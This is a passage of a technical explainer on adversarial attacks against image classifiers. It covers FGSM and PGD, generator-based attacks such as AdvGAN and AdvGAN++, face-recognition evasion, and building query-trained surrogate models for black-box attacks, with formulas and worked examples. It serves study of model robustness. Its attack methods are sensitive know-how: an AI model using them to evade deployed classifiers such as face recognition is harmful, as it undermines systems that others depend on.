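# Generative networks that produce adversarial perturbations, and why black-box attacks through distilled surrogate models are weak

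## What is an adversarial perturbation, and what can a black-box attacker see?

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, chosen to make a machine-learning model misclassify the result. In the standard case, an attacker changes the pixels of a photograph by amounts too small for a person to notice, and a neural network that had labelled the photograph correctly now gives it another label, often with high confidence. Researchers have studied images most, but *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) points out that malware detectors, speech recognisers and text classifiers have the same weakness.

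Normally the attacker has to look inside the model under attack (the target model) and do a new calculation for every image. A generator is a network that learns to output a suitable perturbation for any image in a single pass, so the heavy computation happens only once, during training. If the target only answers queries, the attacker can train their own model, called a surrogate, to imitate it. The attacker then fools the surrogate and hopes that the target misclassifies the same images. This often fails, for reasons that depend on how a classifier turns pixels into an answer and how an attacker exploits that process.

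### Classifiers, losses and gradients

A classifier takes a list of numbers, x, and returns a probability for each class. For example, each handwritten digit in the MNIST dataset is a greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels, so x is a list of 784 numbers between 0 and 1. The network first computes a raw score, called a logit, for each class. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1. The predicted label, f(x), is the class with the largest probability.

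The loss L(x, y) measures how badly the classifier does on an input x whose correct class is y. The usual choice is cross-entropy, which here is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the classifier gave to y. The loss is about 0.01 when that probability is 0.99, and about 4.6 when it is 0.01. Training computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the network's parameters and adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss. An attacker instead keeps the parameters fixed and computes the gradient with respect to the input. This input gradient, ∇ₓL, has one entry per pixel, and each entry is the rate at which the loss changes as that pixel gets brighter.

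The attack would be trivial without a limit on the change, since anyone can replace a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog. Researchers therefore limit the size of the perturbation δ to a bound ε. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) describes the common measures of size. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single pixel, so a bound of ε lets the attacker alter every pixel by up to ε. The L2 norm is Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. A change that is larger under one norm can be smaller under the other. Shifting all 784 pixels of a digit by 0.1 gives an L-infinity size of 0.1 and an L2 size of 2.8, while turning one black pixel white gives 1.0 on both.

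Neither norm measures how noticeable a change is to people. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) says such bounds describe real attackers in only a highly limited way. But it defends using them, arguing that a model that fails against these restricted attackers will almost certainly fail against less restricted ones.

Attackers also differ in their goals. An untargeted attack succeeds when the model outputs any label other than the correct one, f(x + δ) ≠ y. A targeted attack succeeds only when the model outputs a class t that the attacker picked in advance, f(x + δ) = t.

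### Two standard attacks

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which needs one gradient and one step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y))

The sign function keeps only the direction of each gradient entry, so every pixel is brightened or darkened by ε, whichever would raise the loss. A targeted attack replaces y with the chosen class t and subtracts the step to lower the loss for that class.

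Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats this with smaller steps of size α and computes a new gradient each time:

xₖ₊₁ = Π( xₖ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xₖ, y)) )

Here Π is the projection. If a step moves a pixel more than ε from its original value, Π moves it back to that limit. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, treat both methods as ways to find the perturbation within the bound that maximises the loss. They ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around single images and found that the runs ended at different perturbations with very similar losses. They therefore conjectured that an attacker who uses only gradients will not do much better than PGD. The paper also uses PGD in a defence called adversarial training, in which the classifier learns from the perturbed images to resist them.

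How much the extra steps help depends on the attacker's goal. Carlini and Wagner ran FGSM on a classifier for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour images in ten classes, and made ε as large as necessary. The method reached the easiest wrong class for 99% of images, a randomly chosen class for 51%, and the hardest class for 1%. An iterated version succeeded on all images in all three cases.

### Why many tiny changes add up

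Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy explained the effect with a linear model, and the arithmetic is short enough to do in full. Let the model compute a score s = w·x + b, where w holds one weight per pixel, and let it answer "seven" when s is positive and "three" when s is negative. The attacker wants to push the score down and may change each pixel by at most ε. The best choice is to lower every pixel with a positive weight by ε and raise every pixel with a negative weight by ε. Each pixel then takes ε|wᵢ| off the score, and the total change is

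Δs = −ε · (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|)

Suppose that the image has 784 pixels, that the weights have an average absolute value of 0.05, and that ε is 0.1. The score falls by 0.1 × 784 × 0.05 = 3.92. An image that started at s = 3, which a logistic model reads as a 95% probability of "seven", ends at −0.92, or about 28%. No pixel moved by more than a tenth of its range. (The sum ignores the rule that pixels must stay between 0 and 1, which would cost the attacker some of the effect.)

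Random noise of the same size barely changes the score. If each pixel randomly goes up or down by 0.1, the contributions mostly cancel, and when all weights have magnitude 0.05, the typical shift is 0.1 × 0.05 × √784 = 0.14. The attack shifts the score 28 times as much only because its signs match the signs of the weights, so an attacker who guesses those signs poorly gets a shift closer to 0.14. The attack's advantage over noise also grows with image size, because its shift grows in proportion to the number of pixels, n, while the typical shift from noise grows only with √n.

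Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy tried this on a linear model, a logistic regression that classified images as threes or sevens. Its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99% at ε = 0.25.

Deep networks are not linear, and it is an open question how far the linear explanation applies to them. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy argued that they behave linearly enough near any given image. An experiment in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) is evidence against this. A network built from piecewise-linear units divides the input space into regions within which it is exactly linear. In the experiment, the original image and the FGSM image lay in different regions, with more boundaries along the FGSM direction than along a random one.

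The dependence on image size has better support. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, shrank the same high-resolution pictures to a range of sizes, which varied the number of pixels but kept the content fixed. They found that attacks needed less distortion as resolution rose. Targeted attacks needed only a little extra distortion, and that extra amount also shrank. They leave open whether the cause is the geometry of high-dimensional data or the architecture of the networks. The linear sum is best taken as a correct account of linear models and a useful intuition for other models.

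### What the attacker can see

Both FGSM and PGD need the target's input gradient, which only someone with the target's parameters can compute directly. A white-box attacker has the parameters throughout. *Generating Adversarial Examples with Adversarial Networks* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2018), which introduced the generator AdvGAN, added the term semi-white-box for an attacker who needs the parameters only while training the generator and can then perturb new images without the target. A black-box attacker never has the parameters, but Carlini, Athalye and colleagues stress that such attackers differ widely in what they do have. The target may return probabilities or only a class, the number of queries may be limited, and the attacker may or may not know the training data.

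| Setting | Available while preparing the attack | Needed for each new image |
|---|---|---|
| White-box | Parameters and gradients | Parameters and gradients |
| Semi-white-box | Parameters and gradients | Nothing from the target |
| Black-box, soft labels | A probability for every class, per query | Further queries, or nothing if the attacker uses a surrogate |
| Black-box, hard labels | The top class only, per query | Further queries, or nothing if the attacker uses a surrogate |
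| Black-box, no queries | Nothing from the target | Nothing from the target |

An attacker can learn much more from soft labels than from hard labels. Suppose the target gives an image an 80% probability of being a seven and 20% of being a one. With soft labels, the attacker can brighten one pixel slightly, query again, and see the 80% fall to 79.9%, which gives an estimate of one entry of the gradient. With hard labels, the target returns "seven" both times, and keeps returning it until a change is large enough to move the image across the boundary between two classes.

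Even with soft labels, estimating one full gradient pixel by pixel takes 785 queries for an MNIST digit and about 150,000 for a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, and PGD needs a new gradient at every step. Better search methods use far fewer queries, but they start again with each image. Attackers use a surrogate because they can compute its gradients without querying the target.

### Transfer, and how to count success

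A surrogate is useful only because of transfer, which means that a perturbation made on one model often fools another. How often it does depends on the target model. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, used an iterated FGSM on ResNet-50 with ε = 16/255 to perturb 1,000 images from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. ResNet-50 itself misclassified 99.6% of the perturbed images. VGG-16, which is also a convolutional network, misclassified 36.5%, and a vision transformer, which has a quite different architecture, misclassified 7.5%.

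Percentages like these are attack success rates, the share of perturbed inputs that produce the error the attacker wanted. Papers differ in which inputs they count. Wang and colleagues divide the number of perturbed images that the target misclassifies by the total number of perturbed images. Their formula doesn't exclude images that the target already got wrong before they were perturbed, so even a figure as low as 7.5% could include mistakes that the vision transformer makes anyway. Other papers count only the inputs that the target got right beforehand. *SoundBreak* (2026), a study of attacks through the audio input of models that also take video and text, uses this rule to keep the model's ordinary errors out of the rate.

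A target model with 80% accuracy on 1,000 test images misclassifies 200 of them before any attack. Suppose an attack makes the model misclassify 300 of the other 800, and the original 200 stay wrong. The success rate is then 500 out of 1,000, or 50%, over all images, but 300 out of 800, or 37.5%, over the images the model initially classified correctly. An attack that changes nothing would score 20% by the first measure and 0% by the second.

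Suppose an untargeted attack has success rate r on the inputs that a target with accuracy a initially classifies correctly. If the target's initial errors remain errors under attack, the rate over all inputs exceeds r by (1 − a)(1 − r). On MNIST, where good classifiers reach about 99% accuracy, this difference is at most about one percentage point. For a less accurate target and a weak attack, it can be most of the reported figure, and transferred attacks tend to be weak. *RobustBlack* (2024), a study of black-box attacks on defended models, similarly cautions that one minus robust accuracy (the share of inputs that a model still classifies correctly under attack) equals the success rate only if the model classified every input correctly before the attack.

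Because a transfer attack involves two models, the images kept for evaluation should be those that the target classifies correctly before they are perturbed. Keeping the images that the surrogate classifies correctly is not enough, since the target may still get some of them wrong.

The number of successful attacks can also depend on how an adversarial example is defined. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues list three definitions in use. The model's label for the perturbed input must differ from the true class of the original input in the first, from the true class of the perturbed input in the second, and from the model's label for the original input in the third. Under the third definition, a perturbation that corrects a model's mistake counts as a success. The three definitions nearly agree for accurate classifiers and small perturbations, which is perhaps why papers do not always say which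 one they use.

### Generative adversarial networks

The generators in this field descend from the generative adversarial network (GAN), which Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, designed for producing realistic synthetic data. It consists of two networks with opposed objectives. The generator G takes random noise z and outputs a sample, such as an image. The discriminator D receives either a real image or one of G's and outputs the probability that it is real. Training plays the two against each other:

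min over G, max over D of E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))]

where E is an average, over real images x in the first term and over noise in the second. D does well by giving real images a high probability and G's images a low one; G does well by making D fail. The inventors compared the pair to counterfeiters and police. In practice training alternates, with one or more updates of D and then one of G, and the gradient that improves G reaches it through D. With unlimited capacity the game would end when G's images follow the same distribution as the real ones and D can only answer one half. AdvGAN adapts this scheme by feeding the generator an image in place of noise and having it output a perturbation. The word "adversarial" in the name refers to the contest between the two networks, and adversarial training in the sense of Mądry and colleagues is something else.

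### Knowledge distillation

Surrogates borrow their training method from knowledge distillation, in which one model learns to reproduce another's outputs. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, wanted to compress large networks into small ones, and they saw that a network's full list of probabilities, its soft label, holds more information than the top class. A picture of a BMW has a tiny chance of passing for a garbage truck, but a far larger one than of passing for a carrot, and these ratios reveal how the network generalises. Since the tiny numbers barely affect the loss, Hinton and colleagues divide every logit zᵢ by a temperature T before the softmax:

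qᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

Logits of 10, 5 and 0 give probabilities of 99.3%, 0.7% and 0.005% at T = 1, and of 67%, 24% and 9% at T = 5. The student network trains at the same temperature to minimise the cross-entropy −Σ pᵢ log qᵢ between the teacher's probabilities p and its own q. Some papers, such as *KDExplainer* (2021), minimise the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ/qᵢ) instead. This leads to the same student, because the two differ only by a term that depends on the teacher alone.

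Distillation can compress a network with little loss of accuracy. On MNIST, a small network made 146 test errors when trained in the ordinary way and 74 when also trained to match a larger network's soft labels at temperature T = 20. The larger network made 67. A black-box attacker cannot set the target's temperature, but one who receives exact probabilities can get the same effect by raising each to the power 1/T and rescaling them to sum to 1. Rounding the probabilities loses some of that information, and an attacker who receives only a hard label has no probabilities to soften.

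The word "distillation" also appears in the name of a defence, defensive distillation. In *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* (2015), Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues trained a network on the soft labels of another network of the same size to protect the new network from attack. They reported that attack success on an MNIST classifier fell from 95.89% to 0.45%. Carlini and Wagner broke the defence in 2016 with attacks that succeeded on every image they tried.

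## How does a generator network learn to produce perturbations?

A generator has to learn a function that maps an image directly to a perturbation. For the linear model that separates sevens from threes, this function would be trivial, because the best perturbation is the same for every seven. For a deep network, the best perturbation depends on the image, so the generator's output has to vary with the image.

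Haldar and Song (2023), in *On Neural Network Approximation of Ideal Adversarial Attack*, examine whether a network can represent an ideal attack, a function that maps each image and its label to the perturbation within the bound that raises the loss the most. They construct this function by moving an image up the loss gradient without leaving the bound. Under certain conditions on the loss (for example, its peaks and saddle points must be finite in number and far enough apart), the function is smooth within regions of the input space and jumps only at the borders between them. A large enough network of ReLU units, which output their input when it is positive and zero otherwise, can approximate such a function to any accuracy, except in thin zones around the borders.

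The network may have to be very large. Under the theorem, the error shrinks at least as fast as N^(−ω/d), where N is the network's width or its number of non-zero parameters, whichever is smaller, ω measures how smooth the ideal attack is, and d is the number of independent ways in which the images vary. With d = 10, halving the error could take a network 1,024 times as wide if ω = 1, or four times as wide if ω = 5. The theorem shows only that a suitable network exists. Whether training finds it depends on the loss that the attacker minimises, and the designs below differ mainly in that loss.

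### Transformation networks

Baluja and Fischer (2017), in *Adversarial Transformation Networks*, trained feed-forward networks to attack several MNIST classifiers and an ImageNet classifier, Inception ResNet v2. In the notation of a review, *Adversarial Examples* (2018), the network g has parameters θ, and training minimises the following sum over the training images:

Σ [ β · L_X(g(x), x) + L_Y(f(g(x)), f(x)) ]

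L_X measures the distance between the altered image and the original, and β weights that distance. L_Y compares the target's outputs on the two images. Baluja and Fischer wanted the chosen class t to rank first while the rest of the output changed as little as possible. Suppose the target assigns an image probabilities of 80% for seven, 15% for one and 5% for nine, and t is nine. A suitable goal would be 56% for nine, 37% for seven and 7% for one, which puts nine first and preserves the ratio between the probabilities of seven and one.

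One version of the generator outputs a perturbation, which the attacker adds to the image. Another is an autoencoder that outputs the whole altered image. Merrigan and Smeaton (2021), in *Using a GAN to Generate Adversarial Examples to Facial Image Recognition*, point out that an autoencoder tends to lose fine detail, which may make the altered images easier to detect.

The survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) reports that perturbations from a similar network by Hayes and Danezis cut the accuracy of target models from 99.4% to 0.77% on MNIST and from 91.4% to 6.8% on CIFAR-10.

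### AdvGAN's objective

Xiao and colleagues developed AdvGAN independently of Baluja and Fischer. Its generator also outputs a perturbation, G(x), but they added a discriminator because the L2 norm doesn't measure what a change looks like. The discriminator penalises changes that make the image look artificial, whatever their norm.

The attack involves three networks. The generator G takes the image x and outputs a perturbation G(x) with the same dimensions. The discriminator D receives both x and x + G(x) and learns to tell them apart. The target f receives x + G(x), and its parameters never change. The generator's loss has one term from the discriminator, one from the target, and one based on the magnitude of the perturbation.

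The misclassification loss comes from Carlini and Wagner. If sᵢ is the target's score for class i on the perturbed image, then

L_adv = E[ max( maxᵢ≠ₜ sᵢ − sₜ, κ ) ]

The difference inside the brackets is how far the highest-scoring other class is ahead of the chosen class t. Xiao and colleagues set κ to 0, so the loss reaches zero as soon as t has the highest score. Cross-entropy would keep rewarding the generator for making the target model more confident in t.

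The GAN loss is the one from the original GAN, with the perturbed image in place of the synthetic one:

L_GAN = E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(x + G(x)))]

The hinge loss penalises perturbations whose L2 norm exceeds a chosen value c, and ignores smaller ones:

L_hinge = E[ max(0, ‖G(x)‖₂ − c) ]

The full objective is a weighted sum, which the generator minimises and the discriminator maximises:

min over G, max over D of L = L_adv + α · L_GAN + β · L_hinge

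Xiao and colleagues do not report their values for α, β or c. These values matter because the three terms conflict. If α or β is large, the generator tends to produce images that look untouched but that the target still classifies correctly. Smaller values make the attack more likely to succeed, but with visible damage to the image.

If the loss had only its first two terms, the generator could redraw a three as a convincing eight, which the target would label an eight and the discriminator would classify as a real digit. Xiao and colleagues counter this by limiting the size of the perturbation and by drawing the discriminator's real images from the original class, so that a perturbed three has to look like a real three. Merrigan and Smeaton saw a similar problem with faces. When they relaxed the penalty on pixel changes, a generator targeting a particular person began to alter the structure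 of the face.

### One training step

Suppose that the attacker wants the target to label every digit an eight, and that the current image shows a three. The numbers in this example are illustrative. The generator outputs a perturbation with an L2 norm of 4.0. On the perturbed image, the target's scores are 6.0 for three, 4.5 for eight and less for every other class. The discriminator gives the original image a 90% probability of being real and the perturbed one 30%. With c = 3, α = 1 and β = 0.5, the loss is

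L_adv = max(6.0 − 4.5, 0) = 1.5

L_GAN = ln 0.9 + ln(1 − 0.3) = −0.105 − 0.357 = −0.462

L_hinge = max(0, 4.0 − 3.0) = 1.0

L = 1.5 + 1 × (−0.462) + 0.5 × 1.0 = 1.538

Two updates follow. The first adjusts the discriminator's parameters to raise L_GAN, which makes it better at separating the two images. The second holds the discriminator fixed and adjusts the generator's parameters θ to lower L. By the chain rule, the gradient for this second update is

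∂L/∂θ = ∂L/∂G(x) · ∂G(x)/∂θ

The first factor is the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels of the perturbation. It is the sum of three parts:

- The target contributes ∇s₃ − ∇s₈, the difference between the input gradients of the scores for three and eight. This is the only point at which the attack needs the target's parameters.
- The discriminator contributes −α∇D / (1 − D), so that lowering the loss moves the perturbed image towards what the discriminator accepts as real.
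- The hinge contributes β · G(x) / ‖G(x)‖₂, which shrinks the whole perturbation in proportion. It vanishes once the norm falls below c.

FGSM uses the gradient of the loss with respect to the image to alter that one image, then discards the gradient. Generator training multiplies this kind of gradient by ∂G(x)/∂θ and uses the result to update the generator's parameters, which also affects the perturbations for other images.

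Suppose that after the update the scores are 5.2 for three and 4.8 for eight, the discriminator gives the perturbed image 40%, and the norm is 3.6. If the discriminator's output for the original image hasn't changed, L is now 0.4 − 0.616 + 0.3 = 0.084. The target still classifies the image as a three, but by a much smaller margin. Once eight has the highest score, L_adv is zero for this image, and only the other two terms affect its perturbation.

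In their experiments, Xiao and colleagues replaced the logarithms in L_GAN with squared errors, because earlier work found that this makes GAN training more stable. The discriminator then minimises (D(x) − 1)² + D(x + G(x))², and the generator minimises (D(x + G(x)) − 1)². In the example, the generator's loss falls from 0.49 to 0.36. They trained on batches of 128 images with a learning rate of 0.001 and took the structure of G and D from networks that translate one kind of image into another.

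The chosen class t appears in the loss but is not an input to the generator, so a generator trained with these formulas learns to target only one class. An attacker who wants to target any of ten digits has to train ten generators. Merrigan and Smeaton describe a later design, AI-GAN, that removes this restriction by giving the generator the chosen class as an input.

### From an L2 penalty to an L-infinity bound

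The objective penalises the L2 norm of the perturbation, but Xiao and colleagues report their results under L-infinity bounds of 0.3 on MNIST, where pixels run from 0 to 1, and 8 on CIFAR-10, presumably on the usual scale from 0 to 255. The penalty does not enforce these bounds. If c is 3, a perturbation that turns nine black MNIST pixels fully white has an L2 norm of 3 and incurs no penalty, even though it changes each of those pixels by 1.0, more than three times the bound. Conversely, shifting all 784 pixels by 0.3 stays within the bound but incurs a penalty, because its L2 norm is 8.4.

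The L2 norm would guarantee the bound only if it were kept below 0.3. Spread evenly over an MNIST digit, such a perturbation would change each pixel by about 0.01, far less than the bound allows. Even then, the hinge would only discourage larger perturbations, since they can still reduce the total loss if they lower the misclassification loss by more than they raise the penalty.

Another step must therefore enforce the bound, but Xiao and colleagues do not describe it. The obvious candidate is clipping, which replaces any entry of G(x) above 0.3 with 0.3 and any entry below −0.3 with −0.3. Another possibility is a final layer whose output always stays within that range.

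Anyone trying to reproduce the published success rates also has to guess when the clipping happens, which affects the results. If it happens only at test time, the target receives perturbations unlike those in training, and a generator that relied on a few large changes loses most of their effect. If it also happens during training, the generator learns to work within the bound, but a pixel beyond the limit no longer receives any gradient from the target. The hinge would then have no effect on MNIST for values of c above 8.4, because no clipped perturbation could reach c.

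### Success rates, speed and appearance

AdvGAN succeeded on nearly every image when the generator had trained on the target's own gradients. Xiao and colleagues tested three MNIST classifiers, which they call A, B and C, and two CIFAR-10 classifiers:

| Dataset | Target model | Accuracy on unaltered images | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | A | 99.0% | 97.9% |
| MNIST | B | 99.2% | 97.1% |
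| MNIST | C | 99.1% | 98.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-32 | 92.4% | 94.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | Wide ResNet-34 | 95.0% | 99.3% |

All of these attacks are targeted, and about a tenth of MNIST images already belong to the chosen class. Xiao and colleagues do not specify whether they excluded those images, and counting them as successes would inflate the success rate. The effect would be small at these rates, since 98.3% for model C would still mean 98.1% on the other images. The uncertainty matters more for the much lower rates that AdvGAN reached in some black-box tests.

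Once trained, the generator produced 1,000 perturbed images in under 0.01 seconds. FGSM took 0.06 seconds, and an optimisation attack that searches for the best perturbation for each image took over three hours. The generator can be faster than FGSM because it needs only one forward pass through itself, while FGSM needs a forward and a backward pass through the target.

These times exclude the generator's training time, which Xiao and colleagues do not report. Suppose training takes one hour. The optimisation attack needs at least 10.8 seconds per image, so the generator makes up that hour after about 330 images. Compared with FGSM, it needs at least 60 million images to do so. If each PGD step takes as long as FGSM, 40 steps take 2.4 seconds per 1,000 images, and the generator makes up the hour after about 1.5 million images. The speed is useful to someone who needs many perturbations or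 needs them immediately. Xiao and colleagues suggest using the generator for adversarial training, but the target keeps changing during that process, so the generator would have to keep training too.

For larger images, Xiao and colleagues attacked Inception-v3, an ImageNet classifier, using 100 images of 299 by 299 pixels from a 2017 attack competition. Each attack targeted a random wrong class with an L-infinity bound of 0.01, and all 100 succeeded. They do not explain how a generator that takes no class as input could target a different class for each image. Doing so would require either many generators or an input that the formulas omit.

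Xiao and colleagues then asked 50 online workers to compare each perturbed image with its original. A worker saw the pair for two seconds, then had unlimited time to choose the more realistic image. In 500 choices, the workers picked the perturbed image 49.4% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The reported margin of 1.96 percentage points looks too narrow, since a 95% interval for 500 independent choices would run from about 45% to 54%.

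The result is good evidence that people could not easily spot these perturbations, but weak evidence that the discriminator was the reason, because the workers saw no images from any other attack. On a scale from 0 to 1, a bound of 0.01 allows a change of two or three brightness levels out of 255, and people might have missed an FGSM perturbation of that size just as often.

### AdvGAN++

In *AdvGAN++*, Mangla, Jandial and colleagues (2019) gave the generator random noise and the output of the target's last convolutional layer, a compact summary of the image, instead of the image itself. The generator outputs the whole adversarial image rather than a perturbation. They reasoned that these internal features are more sensitive to attack than pixels are, and that a generator that starts from them needs no layers of its own to analyse the image. They kept the discriminator but replaced the hinge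 with a plain L2 penalty, which discourages changes of any size, not only those above a threshold.

They report higher success rates than AdvGAN's on all three targets: 98.4% against 97.9% on MNIST model C, 97.2% against 94.7% on ResNet-32, and 99.92% against 99.3% on Wide ResNet-34. The MNIST comparison appears to use the wrong AdvGAN figure. Xiao and colleagues report 98.3% for model C and 97.9% for model A, so the gain on MNIST is 0.1 percentage points, not 0.5.

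More seriously, the AdvGAN++ attack is untargeted. It minimises the probability of the correct class, so any wrong answer counts as a success. AdvGAN's figures are for targeted attacks, which are harder, and that difference alone could produce gains of this size. Mangla and colleagues also do not state how large their perturbations were. Their comparison therefore does not show that internal features are a better starting point than pixels.

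The AdvGAN++ generator takes the target's internal features as input, so it needs the target layers that produce them for every new image. This gives up the main advantage of the semi-white-box setting. Merrigan and Smeaton, who adapted AdvGAN++ to faces, avoided this problem by distilling their generator and the target layers it uses into a single smaller network. This reduced the number of parameters from 22.1 million to 2.1 million, making the network small enough for a phone, and the success rate stayed at 0.98.

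### Does the discriminator earn its cost?

Some attacks need a discriminator. Sharif and colleagues attacked face recognition with eyeglass frames that a person could print and wear. The frames have to be visible to a camera, so a norm bound is of little use. Instead, they have to look like frames people ordinarily wear. *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attack in Computer Vision* (2022) describes the method, called the adversarial generative net, which trains a GAN on many images of real frames. An added loss rewards frames that mislead the recogniser, either into any error or into naming a particular person. *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems* (2023) describes the aim as an inconspicuous frame with a more natural pattern. The discriminator keeps the frames inconspicuous by comparing them with real ones, whereas other attacks use a norm bound for this.

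AdvGAN has both a discriminator and a bound, so it is less obvious what the discriminator adds. Xiao and colleagues tested this on MNIST by training generators with parts of the loss removed and applying the same bound of 0.3 to each:

| Loss | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Misclassification loss and plain L2 norm | 86.2% |
| Misclassification loss and hinge on the L2 norm | 91.1% |
| Full loss, with the discriminator | 98.3% |

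The first loss is described as similar to Baluja and Fischer's, but it lacks the term that preserves the order of the other classes, so the 86.2% figure does not measure how well transformation networks perform.

A plausible explanation for the gain from the hinge is that it stops shrinking the perturbation once its norm is down to c, which leaves room for a safer margin from the boundary between the two classes. With κ at 0, the misclassification loss has no further effect once the chosen class scores highest. A plain norm penalty keeps shrinking the perturbation after that, until the image is back at the boundary, where a small error by the generator leaves it on the wrong side.

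The gain from the discriminator is harder to explain. Adding it cut the share of failed attacks from 8.9% to 1.7%, although its purpose is to make images realistic rather than mislead the target. If optimisation were perfect, an extra term in the generator's loss could reduce the misclassification loss only by changing the balance between that loss and the penalty on size. Xiao and colleagues suggest that AdvGAN's high success rates may come from images that lie closer to real ones. The discriminator may also have made training easier, or the weights may have suited the full loss better than the versions with terms removed. Xiao and colleagues report one figure per loss, with no repeated runs, and do not say whether they tuned the weights separately for each, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

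Merrigan and Smeaton reached the opposite conclusion. Their target was FaceNet, a network that turns a face into a list of 128 numbers, so that two photographs of the same person get similar lists. They trained generators on about 200,000 photographs of celebrities to move any face's list towards that of the actor Nicolas Cage, and tested them on a separate collection. They then removed the discriminator and trained again. They also blurred the perturbed images, a simple defence that can wash out a perturbation:

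| Version | Threshold for pixel changes | Success rate | After blurring | Minutes per training epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With discriminator | 0.2 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 20 |
| With discriminator | 0.1 | 0.98 | 0.87 | 20 |
| With discriminator | 0.001 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 20 |
| Without discriminator | 0.1 | 0.98 | 0.59 | 15 |

With the threshold kept at 0.1, removing the discriminator did not change the success rate before blurring. Removing it also cut the time per epoch (one pass through the training images) by a quarter and made training more stable, which allowed a learning rate ten times as high. The added stability is useful in practice because Merrigan and Smeaton had found the three-part loss difficult to balance. They concluded that the discriminator is unnecessary when the aim is noise that people can't see.

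Part of their argument is that the discriminator gave every image, perturbed or not, a probability of about 0.5 of being real, so it had learned nothing and could not help train the generator. But a GAN's discriminator should also end up at 0.5 when training succeeds, so this result doesn't show whether the discriminator never learned or the generator learned to beat it. A better test would be to train a new discriminator from scratch on the images from each generator, trained with or without the original discriminator. If the perturbations were easier to detect when the generator had trained without it, the original discriminator had been useful.

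Merrigan and Smeaton's blurring results also count against the conclusion. Blurring reduced the success rate by 11 percentage points with the discriminator and by 39 without it. The discriminator may steer the generator away from fine-grained noise, which blurring removes easily, and towards broader changes that look like part of a face. Only two trained networks were compared, so chance could account for some of the difference. Still, it is the largest effect of the discriminator in either paper, and they do not discuss it.

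The two papers conflict less than their conclusions suggest, because both are compatible with the view that a discriminator matters more as the permitted change grows. The eyeglass frames are the extreme case. Merrigan and Smeaton found that without a discriminator their images got rapidly worse as they allowed larger pixel changes, and the MNIST bound of 0.3 is three times the threshold at which they found the discriminator unnecessary. Their success rate of 0.98 also left little room for improvement, while on MNIST the generator without a discriminator still failed on one image in eleven.

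For small perturbations, an attacker can probably leave out the discriminator and lose little, unless the images will be blurred or similarly processed before they reach the target. The discriminator was originally included to make perturbations less noticeable to people, but this effect remains untested because neither paper showed people images from generators trained with and without one.

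## How does an attacker build a surrogate for a model it can only query?

An attacker without access to the target's gradients needs a surrogate to train a generator like AdvGAN's, and training the surrogate requires labelled images. The attacker can get labels from the target, though each one requires a query. Images are harder to obtain because the attacker usually lacks the target's training data.

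*Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (Papernot, Jha and colleagues, 2016) showed that a hundred images can be enough to start building a surrogate, even when the target returns only hard labels. The attacker uses the partly trained surrogate to choose which images to send to the target next.

### Growing a training set from a hundred images

The attacker collects a small set of ordinary images, such as ten of each digit, and chooses an architecture that suits the task. Three steps then repeat:

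1. Query the target for the label of every new image.
2. Train the surrogate from scratch on all the labelled images.
3. Make one new image from each image in the set, and add the new images to the set.

To make a new image, the attacker uses the surrogate's Jacobian, a table that holds the derivative of each class probability with respect to each pixel. If the target labelled the image x as class y, the new image is

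x_new = x + λ · sign(∇ₓq_y(x))

where q_y(x) is the surrogate's probability for class y, and λ is a step size, 0.1 in most of the experiments. The formula resembles FGSM, but here the attacker wants informative training images, not misclassified ones. Papernot and colleagues reasoned that a surrogate needs the most labels along the directions in which its output changes fastest. When they chose the new images with Gaussian noise instead, the surrogates failed to learn.

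The set doubles each round, so n starting images require n · 2^ρ queries after ρ rounds. A hundred images become 800 after three rounds, 6,400 after six and 102,400 after ten.

Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow limited this growth in *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016) with reservoir sampling, which draws a random sample in one pass through a list. After σ ordinary rounds, the attacker makes new images each round from only κ randomly chosen images in the set. The total number of queries falls to n · 2^σ + κ(ρ − σ). With σ = 3 and κ = 400, ten rounds take 800 + 2,800 = 3,600 queries instead of 102,400.

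After nine rounds, the basic method produced a surrogate that agreed with a neural-network target on 78.0% of MNIST test images. Reversing the sign of λ every three rounds raised agreement to 89.3%. Adding reservoir sampling lowered it to 82.9%, still above the basic method, but required only a small fraction of the queries.

Papernot and colleagues suggest that reversal helps because repeated steps in one direction push pixel values past black or white. Another explanation follows from the formula. A positive step raises the surrogate's probability for the label the target has already given, which moves the image deeper into that class, while a negative step moves it towards the boundary with other classes, where the attacker can least predict the target's label and so learns most from it. *MAZE* (Kariyappa, Prakash and Qureshi, 2020) later described the method using the gradient of the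 loss, which points towards the boundary from the start.

The target does not have to be a neural network. With both refinements, neural surrogates matched 77% to 83% of the labels from four kinds of target, including a nearest-neighbour classifier, which has no gradient. They matched only 49% of a decision tree's labels.

### Tests on remotely hosted models

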